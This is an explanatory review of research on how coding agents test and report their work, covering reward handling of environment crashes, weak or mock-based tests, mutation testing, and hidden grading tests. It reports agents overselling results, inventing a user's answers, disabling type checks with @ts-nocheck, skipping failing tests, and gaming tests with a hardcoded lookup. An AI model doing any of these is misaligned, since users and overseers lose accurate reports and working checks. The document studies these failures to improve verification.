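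Recording zero punishes correct work. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the `average([])` repair, and two are correct, but the test machine crashes while grading one of the correct patches. GRPO would assign these advantages:

| Treatment of the crash | Correct patch, graded | Correct patch, crashed | Each wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 1.22 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| Scored as zero | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
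| Left out of the group | 1.73 | none | −0.58 |

If the crashed patch scores zero, training discourages it exactly as much as the wrong ones. An occasional crash can therefore do more harm than a crash on all five attempts, which would leave every advantage at zero and only waste computing time.

The damage is worse when errors are more common after good behaviour. For example, attempts that run the full test suite might hit a time limit 20% of the time, while other attempts hit it 5% of the time. If half of all patches are correct and a timeout scores zero, the average reward is 0.40 with testing and 0.475 without it. The agent then learns to stop testing, unless testing improves the patches enough to make up the difference.

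The opposite mistake can occur when an agent earns rewards for writing tests that expose bugs. A test with a misspelled import fails on the faulty program, so a careless grader might credit it with finding the bug. Requiring the test to pass on the repaired program mostly solves this, because the misspelled import fails there too. The requirement does not help if the environment breaks during only one of the two runs.

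Counting only failed assertions would be too strict, because a good test of `average([])` raises a `ZeroDivisionError` on the original code before its assertion can compare anything. The grader has to check whether the error arose inside `average` or before the test called it.

### Masking, failing early and labelling

*Masking* means leaving an attempt out of the training update, as in the last row of the table. Tao and colleagues mask failed executions in *EXECCRITIC*. Masking avoids penalizing a correct patch when the machine crashes, but it also means that an agent that breaks its own environment gets no penalty for a wrong patch. It is safest for faults that the agent could not have caused.

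Developers can catch lasting faults before training starts by checking a known correct repair and dropping the task if the tests do not behave as expected. This saves computing time but cannot catch a database that crashes halfway through an attempt. It also changes which projects the agent practises on. For a benchmark, Vergopoulos and colleagues accepted a setup only if at least 95% of the tests passed, and their system succeeded on 514 of 2,377 candidate projects. A training set built the same way would favour projects that are easy to install, where an agent least needs practice at setup.

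Labelling keeps the attempt and records the error as a separate outcome, along with its cause, so that developers can decide whether to retry, mask or penalise the attempt. This requires accurate labels. The AES-Bench comparison showed that a language model can judge quite reliably whether a setup worked, but the cause is harder to establish. Two of HerAgent's researchers independently labelled the main causes of 904 setup failures and agreed on about 70% before discussing them.

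The researchers arrived at those 904 failures by removing the ones with external causes, such as network faults or missing hardware, from a total of 1,019, so only about 11% were external. The agents in that study had to do the setup themselves, so the share could be quite different when agents train in prepared environments. Still, a developer who masked every environment error in that study would have excused mostly the agent's own mistakes.

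### Reporting that the tests did not run

An agent without a working environment can still give an accurate report. For the invented bug, it might write:

> I changed `average` to return 0 for an empty list. I could not run the project's tests because `pytest` stopped while importing `psycopg2` and I had no network access to install it. I called `average([])` and `average([2, 4])` directly and got 0 and 3. I have not tested the code that calls `average`.

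A useful report from the agent includes which command failed and why, what the agent checked instead, and what is still unknown. Writing only "The tests failed because of the environment" would be less useful, since an agent can also blame the environment for a fault in its patch.

There is little direct evidence on how often agents write such reports. The 23-to-52-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found concerns automatic signals, such as exit codes, rather than what agents told users. Pan and colleagues offer somewhat closer evidence from Claude Code, which accepted an environment once it could collect the tests in the container it had been modifying. In 49 of its 57 failures, it produced a finished Dockerfile that did not work. Of these, 22 would not build and 27 built a container in which test collection failed. But the researchers scored the Dockerfiles and deliberately ignored the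 agents' accounts of their own runs, so these numbers don't measure how often agents made false reports.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, two agents set up the Python client for TerminusDB, a database, and both started the server that the client's tests needed. SetupX then ran the tests, and 122 passed. Qwen Code, another coding agent, collected 1,499 tests and stopped without running the ones that use the server. It could accurately have reported that the tests load, but changing "load" to "pass" would have made the claim unsupported.

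## What coding agents do when left to test their own work

Even when its environment works, an agent has to decide whether to run tests and whether to write new ones. Chen and colleagues, whose study distinguished assertions from print statements, examined what six models did when largely left to choose. They started with 3,000 recorded attempts covering all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and later ran 2,000 more with different instructions about testing.

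Every attempt used mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and little else. Its standard prompt contains one sentence on testing, a recommendation to try edge cases. Chen and colleagues searched the trajectories for new Python test files, which they recognised by names such as `test_average.py`. They counted the assertions in those files, along with print statements that displayed a value from the running program, but not those that printed a fixed message such as "Test passed".

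| Model | Tasks resolved | Tasks with a new test file | Assertions per task | Printed values per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few files | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

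The last two columns are averages over the tasks where the model wrote a test file. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for nearly every task and resolved fewer tasks than GPT-5.2, which wrote them for only 12 of the 500.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84.9% of the tasks it resolved and 79.7% of those it did not, while for Kimi K2 Thinking the two rates were almost identical. Across all six models, agents ran their new test files more often on unresolved tasks, an average of 6.5 times, compared with 4.8 on resolved ones. Hard tasks probably lead to both more testing and more failures, so comparing a model's successes with its own failures cannot show whether testing helped either.

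The 2.4% figure for GPT-5.2 is easy to misread. Chen and colleagues counted new test files, so they did not count an agent that ran the project's existing tests, or one that checked its patch with a single command:

```
python -c "from stats import average; print(average([]))"
```

GPT-5.2 may have checked many of its patches in these ways. Its result shows that a model can do well on this benchmark without writing new test files, but not that it can do well without checking its work.

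### What the test files contained

The new test files had about five printed values for every assertion. Printing a value can be a good way to investigate a bug, and an agent that prints `average([])` and reads the output carefully has made a substantive check. But the agent has to reread the output after each edit, whereas an assertion repeats the comparison every time it runs.

Over half of the assertions in each model's files required an exact value. Another 15% to 20% checked only something basic, such as whether a result existed or had the right type. On average, about a fifth of the commands that ran these files returned a nonzero exit code. Some of these failures were presumably useful, but the exit code covers the whole command, so a missing package could also have caused them.

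### Asking for more tests, or fewer

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. Each model attempted the same 500 tasks again. Input tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, are one measure of cost.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where behaviour changed as asked | Tasks resolved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
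|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved tasks was statistically significant, but the changes in cost were significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 wrote 19.8% more output for the same number of repairs.

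This is reasonable evidence that telling GPT-5.2 to write test files wasted computing time on these tasks. The evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner could safely stop writing them is weaker. Both resolved fewer tasks, and the intervals allow for losses of around six percentage points. Across the two models, 113 tasks went from resolved to unresolved and 91 went the other way. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven, so it is still unclear whether stopping makes these models resolve fewer tasks.

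GPT-5.2 resolved the same number of tasks with each prompt, but 27 of the tasks it resolved with the new prompt were ones it had failed with the original, and it failed another 27 that it had previously resolved. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so some or all of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Some of the original runs also used a slightly different version of the scaffold.

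The models that stopped writing test files could still run the existing tests, which are extensive in many of these projects, so the experiment mostly compares different ways of checking rather than checking with not checking. It also doesn't show whether the extra tests could have detected a wrong patch. If most of them could not, writing them would probably raise costs without producing more repairs, which is the pattern GPT-5.2 showed.

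### Common perfunctory checks

The invented patch to `average` handles `None` but still raises an error for an empty list. An agent could "test" it in several ways without finding the bug, or find the bug and leave it out of the report.

One way is to print results without asserting anything:

```python
try:
    print("Result:", average([]))
except Exception as error:
    print("Caught:", error)
print("All tests complete")
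```

This does call the function on an empty list. It prints "Caught: division by zero", then "All tests complete", and exits with code zero. An agent will find the bug if it reads every line, but not if it checks only the last line or the exit code.

*Happy-path tests* use only ordinary inputs. The test on `[2, 4]` is one, and adding `[1, 2, 3]` and `[10]` would produce three passes without testing the problem described in the complaint. These tests are easy to write because the right answer is obvious.

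*Mocking* replaces part of a program with a stand-in that returns whatever the test tells it to. It is useful for testing a shop's checkout without charging a real credit card. It is useless when the stand-in replaces the very code the test is supposed to check:

```python
with mock.patch("stats.average", return_value=0):
    assert stats.average([]) == 0
```

The assertion looks ideal, but the real `average` never runs.

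An agent can also run the program, see what it does, and write that down as the expected result. For the faulty patch, this might produce:

```python
with pytest.raises(ZeroDivisionError):
    average([])
```

This test passes only if the call raises the error, so it passes on the broken patch and would fail on a correct one, like the toxic tests that Jain and colleagues found. Tests copied from a program's output can help a developer reorganise code without changing its behaviour, but here the existing behaviour is the bug that needs fixing.

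Some tests never run the changed code. An agent might edit `average`, run `pytest tests/test_formatting.py`, and accurately report that all 48 tests pass. Unless the formatting code calls `average`, that result is no evidence that the edit works.

Finally, an agent may run a good test but leave the failure out of its report. For example, if the output is "1 failed, 47 passed", it is misleading for the agent to write only "47 tests pass".

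### Assertions in agent-written pull requests

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project, which its developers review before merging it. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined the tests in 33,596 pull requests written by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They came from 2,807 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and the agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025.

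Banik and colleagues combined a pull request's changes to each test file, which gave 86,156 sets of changes. A program then searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the sets into eight categories. Five counted as weak: no assertion, a check that something exists, a bare true-or-false check, a check that a mock received a call, and a comparison with a snapshot of earlier output. Three counted as strong: a comparison with a value; a check for errors, contents or types; and a combination of different strong checks.

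By this measure, 80.2% of the changes had weak assertions or none. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 384 and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77). The program's category matched the human label 86.7% of the time.

The 80.2% figure probably overstates the problem, because the program analyzed only the added lines. Suppose a test file already loops over a table of inputs and expected results, and an agent adds a row for the empty list. The new row is a good check, but it contains no assertion. Banik and colleagues therefore also report results for test files that the agents created from scratch, which the program could analyze in full. The share of these files with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the 80.2% largely describes one agent in the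 first half of 2025.

The form of an assertion also says little about whether it can catch a particular fault. The test that expects a `ZeroDivisionError` would count as strong, even though it protects the bug. The following test would count as having no assertion:

```python
def test_empty_list():
    average([])
```

Yet the test fails on the broken patch, because the error stops it. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that they do not count tests that detect a fault by crashing, and they did not run any of the tests on faulty code.

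Strong assertions appeared in 25.6% of the changes for bug fixes and 18.2% of those for new features, perhaps because bug reports more often give the agent the expected result.

Human reviewers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests had only weak assertions or none, compared with 59.7% of those that combined several kinds of strong assertion. However, the second group contained much larger changes in more popular projects. After Banik and colleagues adjusted for size, agent, popularity, type of task and programming language, the odds of merging were 1.28 times as high for the group with the strongest assertions, so reviewers may have valued good tests somewhat.

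### Are people's tests any better?

Banik and colleagues had no human comparison group, but *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compares 18,375 merged pull requests involving an agent with 95,759 that show no sign of one, drawn from 391 Java projects. It compares pull requests within the same project and adjusts for the size of the change.

The odds that a test contained an *oracle*, the part that decides whether the result is right, were 1.71 times as high for tests added with an agent's help as for tests in the human pull requests. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, they found no difference in how much of the changed program code the tests ran. These results make it hard to blame weak tests on agents alone. However, the study included only merged work, developers contributed to the agents' pull requests, and some of the "human" pull requests probably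 involved an agent that left no trace.

The agents' pull requests also added tests more often and modified or deleted them less often. Changing an old test requires understanding what it was for, and agents may be poor at this. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Code and two other agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the program's new behaviour. The agents worked in response to failures, so they had no reason to look at an outdated test that passed.

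There is also some evidence that agents' tests miss the changed code. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Milanese and colleagues, studied agents' pull requests that changed both code and tests, and measured what share of the newly added lines of program code ran during testing. The agents' tests raised that share in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Existing tests already ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java, which may partly explain the Java result. In Python they ran only 27.0%, which left far more room for improvement. Because a line can run without any assertion checking what it did, these figures overstate how well the agents' tests checked the new code.

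### False reports in real sessions

Pull requests preserve the tests but usually not what the agent told the user while it worked, so researchers need records of whole sessions to study that. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 sessions. Some come from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions that developers agreed to make public between January and April 2026, and the rest come from Transluce's own work.

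Transluce looked for *overselling*, where an agent describes its work to the user more favorably than the evidence in the session supports. This includes calling something verified when it never checked, leaving out errors, and claiming work that did not happen. Overselling largely overlaps with unfaithful reporting.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged every session using written criteria. Transluce developed the criteria by running them on 100 random sessions, reading the cases marked severe, and comparing some verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict to catch false alarms. The judge rated each session by its worst moment, so a false claim still counted even if the agent later corrected it.

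Transluce reports that agents oversold their work in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. In 1.8% of sessions the overselling was severe, meaning that it was blatant or had serious consequences. In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, the rates were 5.7% overall and 0.1% for severe cases. The difference shows how much the rate depends on the users and their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions, so 34.7% is not an average across current agents.

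In one mild case, a user reported that a link was missing from a web page. The agent deployed the code, requested the page, and correctly noted that the site had redirected it to a login screen. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although it could not see the page. The site would have redirected the agent with or without the link, so the check was perfunctory as a test of the link.

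In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product's design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

Transluce also measured how often agents weakened or avoided a check without permission, which it calls *monitor evasion*. This happened in 14.7% of the public sessions and was severe in 1.9%, though almost half of the severe cases came from a single user's sessions. One agent, faced with many type errors, added `@ts-nocheck`, an instruction to skip type checking, to the top of every file in two folders. In other sessions, agents left out tests, claiming the failures were unrelated to their changes, but they seldom confirmed that the failures had existed before.

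In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and looked for places where a developer objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 extracted these episodes, then reviewed its own findings and discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be real.

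Inaccurate reporting featured in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. This is a share of complaints rather than sessions. Even if each of these episodes came from a different session, no more than 18% of sessions would be affected. Transluce's rate for the public sessions is almost twice as high, which is plausible because its judge also counted false claims that the user never noticed or never challenged.

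Tang and colleagues found that developers had to correct agents less often over time, but that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of the remaining problems. Part of that growth may come from a shift towards command-line sessions, which became more common during the study and have a higher rate of inaccurate reporting than code editors (26.66% of episodes compared with 20.36%). When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that agents' code has improved faster than the accuracy of their reports about it.

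The type of work probably matters too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that overselling is both more common and more visible on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. This is the impression of one researcher who often gives agents such tasks, but it would help explain why measured rates vary so much.

### When a summary replaces the evidence

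A long session eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many scaffolds respond with *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. The agent then relies on the summary for the results of its earlier tests, and an error in the summary can lead it to report a failed run as a success.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. A user had Claude Code run a script that sent queries to an online service and was meant to save the answers in a file.

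1. The first two queries appeared to succeed, and their results showed up in the terminal.
2. The script ran out of time, and the system stopped it before it could save those results. It returned exit code 143, which indicates that something outside the program ended it.
3. Claude Code compacted the session. The summary listed the first two queries as completed, with their results, and omitted the fact that the script had been stopped.
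4. A new session, running on a different version of the model, started from the summary and treated the two results as established.
5. The user eventually opened the output file. It contained eleven failed queries and no successful ones.

In its summary, the agent confused output shown on the screen with output the program had saved. The proposed fix is to keep each command's exit code with its results and mark the results as unconfirmed if the command did not finish normally.

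The evidence is very thin, with only a single case of the failure in the title. The report describes three more failures from the same user over the same two days, but none clearly involves a summary. In one, the agent described a database process as working when it had been failing silently for twenty days. The report also does not explain how a script that was stopped before saving its results left a file with eleven entries, which may have come from another run.

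*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a somewhat larger study, suggests that the problem is real. It traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent had been following a specific entry in a summary. No earlier output supported 22 of those entries, and 3 contradicted the output. The runs came from only ten scenarios, and the study examined only failures, so it does not show how often an unsupported entry causes harm.

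Summaries can also lose the limits of a task. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. It then followed an instruction in the summary to remove the function "from everywhere", and broke the program. The mistake was visible because the tests failed. An invented test result is harder to catch because it removes the agent's reason to rerun the test.

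Keeping the full history may not be enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods using four advanced models on three sets of long tasks. No method consistently beat an ordinary summary written by the model, even when the agent could consult a file of everything the summary replaced. The comparison measured task success, not the accuracy of the agents' reports, so a saved history might still make those reports more accurate. But an agent won't consult the history unless it doubts the summary. In the July case, neither the new session nor a separate chat model the user consulted requested the output file.

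## Testing a check by breaking the code it checks

A tester can measure a check's counterfactual sensitivity by running it on code with known faults. For a check that passes on an agent's patch, the sensitivity is the share of wrong versions on which the same check fails:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{wrong versions the check fails}}{\text{wrong versions tried}}$$

The procedure has four steps:

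1. Run the check on the patched code.
2. Undo the patch but keep the check, and run it on the original code.
3. Restore the patch, plant a deliberate fault in it, and run the check again. Repeat with other faults.
4. Compare the results, setting aside any run that broke for an unrelated reason, such as a missing import.

### Three tests for one bug

The invented agent was supposed to make `average([])` return 0, but it handled `None` instead. A correct repair would be:

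```python
def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

Here is how three possible tests turn out on each version of the code:

| Test | Original code | Agent's patch for `None` | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `average([2, 4]) == 3` | pass | pass | pass |
| `average(None) == 0` | fail | pass | fail |
| `average([]) == 0` | fail | fail | pass |

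One run on the original code is enough to reveal that the test on `[2, 4]` shows nothing about the fix.

The test on `None` fails before the patch and passes after it, as an agent would hope, but it is based on the same misreading as the patch. The change from fail to pass shows that the patch altered the behaviour being tested, but the user had complained about something else.

Only the check `average([]) == 0` fails on the wrong patch. An agent that trusts its patch might conclude that the check is wrong and delete it.

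Fail-to-pass is therefore a useful filter, but it isn't sufficient. When an agent checks a test against its own patch, the test can pass even though both are wrong. Researchers who have the developers' repair can require the test to pass on that instead (a measure called Base-to-Gold success), but this can still accept weak tests. For example, a test that calls `average([])` without asserting anything fails on the original code because the call raises an error, and passes on the correct repair, but it would also pass on a patch that wrongly returned 1.

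### Tests that find the bug but accept a wrong repair

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library. When printing formulas, SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators, which changed the formulas' meaning. One test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong output. It failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, but it also passed on a patch that simplified the formula without fixing the bug. A test that required the exact correct output failed on that patch.

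To measure how much this matters, the study took tests from four test-writing systems and had a language model write plausible but wrong variants of the developers' repair for each task. It then sorted the tests into three groups. *Misaligned* tests rejected the developers' repair. The rest were fail-to-pass tests, and for each one the study counted the variants it accepted that the project's own test rejected. It split these tests at the median, calling the half that accepted fewer variants *rigorous* and the other half *lax*. A coding agent running on GPT-5-mini then attempted each task with and without the test as guidance.

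| Kind of test | Cases | Resolved without the test | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

On average, only the rigorous tests helped. They may have come from issues that stated the expected behaviour more clearly, but easier tasks are unlikely to explain the gain, because the agent did about equally well on the rigorous and lax groups when it had no test. The drop for misaligned tests is smaller and may partly reflect variation between runs.

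When the same agent wrote patches and tests together, it left 166 tasks unresolved. In 80 of them, its test correctly failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix, but the test also passed with the agent's wrong patch, and the agent stopped after seeing it pass.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* plants faults in a program automatically. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. A test *kills* a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, and a mutant that no test kills *survives* (*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, 2026). The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

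Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, gives the example of changing `<` to `>`, and recommends the method especially when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the results. Suppose a tool makes four mutants of the correct repair, and the test suite contains `average([]) == 0` and `average([2, 4]) == 3`:

| Change | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
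| `return 0` to `return 1` | Wrong answer for an empty list | Killed by the test on `[]` |
| `/` to `*` | Multiplies by the length instead of dividing | Killed by the test on `[2, 4]` |
| `== 0` to `<= 1` | Returns 0 for any list with one item | Survives |
| `== 0` to `<= 0` | None, since a length is never negative | Survives |

The test on `[2, 4]` is useful here, although it could not detect the original bug. The `<= 1` mutant shows that a test is missing, such as `average([5]) == 5`. The `<= 0` mutant is an *equivalent mutant*, which behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. The mutation score is 50%, or 67% if someone recognises this mutant and excludes it. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a score below 100% does not always mean that a test is missing.

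A simpler measure is *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reviews research that found coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's ability to find faults after controlling for the suite's size. A suite's ability to kill mutants does correlate with its ability to find real faults.

However, tests can get a high mutation score on an agent's own patch even when the patch doesn't do what the user wanted, because the score measures only whether the tests detect changes to the code. For example, the wrong patch for `None` might be tested with `average(None) == 0` and `average([2, 4]) == 3`. These tests kill the mutant that changes `is None` to `is not None`, the one that returns 1 instead of 0, and the one that multiplies instead of dividing. The mutation score is 100%, but `average([])` still raises an error.

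*TestSuiteBench* avoids this problem by basing its mutants on a written specification, with each mutant breaking one requirement. It has 165 programs, with an average of 74 mutants each. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it killed only 55.5% of the mutants even though 96.1% of its tests were valid. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, and the other four models killed fewer than 40%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program raised its share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants it killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The model could now look up the right answer for any input, but it still did not choose inputs that would reveal most of the faults.

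Those scores may understate how well the tests would catch ordinary bugs, because the benchmark favours unusually narrow mutants, those that only one of its reference tests kills.

### How a fault escapes a test

A test detects a fault only if three things happen: the test reaches the faulty code, the fault alters the program's state, and the altered state reaches an assertion that notices it. The `<= 1` mutant of `average` shows what happens when each step fails:

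- The project's formatting tests never call `average`, so they never reach the fault.
- `average([2, 4]) == 3` runs the faulty line, but a list of two items takes the same path as before, so nothing changes.
- `average([5]) is not None` gets 0 instead of 5, but the assertion accepts either.
- `average([5]) == 5` completes all three steps and fails.

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested a suite of checks for chat software that rebuilds conversations from messages that can arrive late or twice. The suite had passed the usual trial, since the correct program passed all eleven checks and a version with many faults failed eight. But when they removed only the filter for duplicate messages, the program still passed every check, because a second safeguard rejected the duplicates in the tests for having old sequence numbers.

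Xu and Tao added a check for this, froze the suite, and got ten new mutants from a reader who had not seen the test inputs. The suite killed five. Three of the survivors never changed the program's state, so a stronger assertion could not have caught them. One of these ignored capitalization when comparing session names, and no test used names that differed only in capitalization. The other two survivors changed the state, but no assertion checked the part that changed. Five new inputs, with the existing assertions, killed all five survivors. Because Xu and Tao chose those inputs after studying the survivors, the result does not show how well the improved suite would catch new faults.

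Even a crude mutant can expose weak tests. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks. They ran the resulting tests once on working code and once with the relevant code replaced by a *no-op*, a stand-in that does nothing useful. Among the top models' failures on this check, they repeatedly found extensive tests with assertions too weak to detect that the code was gone.

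One task concerned `handle_mail_rule`, which processes incoming email in the document manager paperless-ngx. The no-op version contained only `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested the function on already-seen messages and asserted that the result was 0, that a call counter was still at 0, and that there were two messages. The no-op version would also pass all three assertions. The reference tests used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read, or that it deleted some and left the mailbox smaller.

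GPT-5.4's test would probably catch a fault that made the function process old messages again, but it could not show that the function processes any messages at all. Even a test that passes a no-op check, by detecting that a function is absent, can miss most of the ways the function could be wrong.

### What it means when no mutant survives

Suppose a test kills every mutant in a random sample. Some of the mutants outside the sample might still escape, and the size of the sample limits how many. If a share *ρ* of all possible mutants would survive, the chance that *M* independent draws include no survivors is (1 − *ρ*)^*M*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound that Mohsin and colleagues use, at 95% confidence:

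$$\rho \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

| Mutants tried, with no survivors | Share that could still escape |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 50 | up to 6% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

The bound assumes that the test stays fixed and that the mutants are independent draws from the same source. An agent that revises its test until it kills ten particular mutants needs ten new ones to measure the revised test. Mutants are often not independent. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports this limitation in its own experiment. Ten changes to one line may all fail the test for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one.

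The bound also covers only the kinds of fault that the source produces. For example, a tool that swaps operators will never produce a patch that repairs the wrong function, no matter how many mutants it makes.

### Using the original code to guide a search

Comparing the patch with the original code takes one extra test run, so an agent can do it for every patch it tries. Before they began training, Mohsin and colleagues tested how much this helps on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B in the same simple scaffold throughout.

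| Procedure | Tasks resolved | Total steps | Steps per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 | 219 |
| Repeated self-review | 36.8% | 189,371 | 1,029 |
| Eight samples | 46.8% | 275,943 | 1,179 |
| Comparing patched and original code | 52.8% | 132,697 | 503 |

In repeated self-review, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. The prompt told the agent to assume that the patch was wrong, work out the expected result from the issue, and try a long list of edge cases. Even so, 78% to 85% of the audits changed no code. The procedure resolved five fewer tasks than a single attempt and took more than four times as many steps.

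The comparison procedure tried up to eight combinations of a place to edit and a way to repair the bug. For each one, the agent wrote a *reproduction*, a script meant to trigger the reported bug. The procedure ran it with the patch in place and again with the patch removed, then scored the patch:

| Result of the reproduction | Score |
|---|---|
| Fails without the patch and passes with it; existing tests pass and the reproduction runs the changed lines | 1.2 |
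| Fails without the patch and passes with it, but one of those two extra checks is missing or fails | 1.0 |
| Passes with the patch, but the run without it gives no verdict | 0.3 |
| Passes both with and without the patch | 0 |

The search stopped at a score of 1.0 or more. If the reproduction passed both times, the procedure moved on from that part of the code to another. It never used the grading tests.

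The procedure resolved more tasks than eight samples did, with 48% of the steps. Since the two methods also differ in how they search and when they stop, the clearest evidence comes from removing one part at a time. Removing the run on the original code lowered the success rate from 52.8% to 47.4%. That change also prevented the procedure from ruling out locations, but removing that feature alone lowered the rate by only 1.6 points, so most of the loss probably came from trusting reproductions that had never triggered the bug. Removing early stopping left the success rate unchanged but increased the steps per resolved task from 503 to 728.

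Used as a reproduction, the invented test `average([2, 4]) == 3` would score 0, and the agent would have to keep working. But the procedure would miss the problem with `average(None) == 0`, which would score 1.2 if the project's existing tests passed, and the search would stop with the wrong patch. Mohsin and colleagues likewise treat a change from fail to pass as evidence only about the behaviour that the reproduction measures.

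### A sensitive test must also accept correct work

A test containing only `assert False` kills every mutant, so *TestSuiteBench* discards any test that fails on the correct program before it counts the mutants killed. A test that rejects 90% of wrong patches is also useless if it rejects 90% of correct ones, because a correct patch is then no more likely to pass than a wrong one.

Tests usually reject correct work in less obvious ways. For example, `str(average([])) == "0"` fails on a repair that returns `0.0`, which Python treats as equal to 0. Trying a test on a single correct repair can also be misleading, because the test may accept that repair and reject another. The test on `None` fails on the repair shown earlier but passes on an equally good one that begins `if not numbers`, because Python treats both `None` and an empty list as false.

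Making a test stricter can help it catch more faulty code but can also make it reject correct code. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes CoHarden, in which an agent writes a test before editing any code, then repeatedly mutates its own repair and tightens the test to catch the mutants it missed. On 433 tasks, tightening raised the share resolved from 61.0% to 69.4%, although it lowered the share of final tests that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' repair from 82.6% to 78.9%. Writing the test first mattered almost as much, since the method resolved 62.4% of tasks without that step, perhaps because tightening a test based on a misread issue does not correct the misreading.

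Correct alternative repairs are harder to produce than mutants, because almost any careless edit breaks a program. Mohsin and colleagues use other repairs that pass the grading tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses equivalent versions of the developers' patch that the existing tests wrongly reject, and has a model revise the tests until both the patch and the equivalent version pass. An agent normally has neither the grading tests nor the developers' patch, but it can write a second repair from the issue and run the same test on it. For the invented bug, a repair beginning `if len(numbers) == 0` would fail `average(None) == 0`, giving the agent a reason to reread the complaint.

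## Hiding the grading tests during training

A developer who trains a coding agent has to decide whether the agent can run the tests that determine its reward. Suppose the grading tests for the invented bug assert that `average([])` is 0 and `average([2, 4])` is 3. An agent that can run them can edit the code, run the tests and stop when both pass. It never has to work out what a correct repair should do, and it could even submit this:

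```python
def average(numbers):
    return {(): 0, (2, 4): 3}[tuple(numbers)]
```

Both tests pass, but the function raises an error for every other list.

If the developer withholds the tests until the agent has finished, the agent's own checks become its only evidence before it submits. Suppose a share *p* of its first patches are correct, its check accepts a share *β* of the wrong ones, and it manages to repair a share *r* of those the check catches. If it leaves its correct patches alone, checking raises its success rate by

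$$(1-p)(1-\beta)\,r$$

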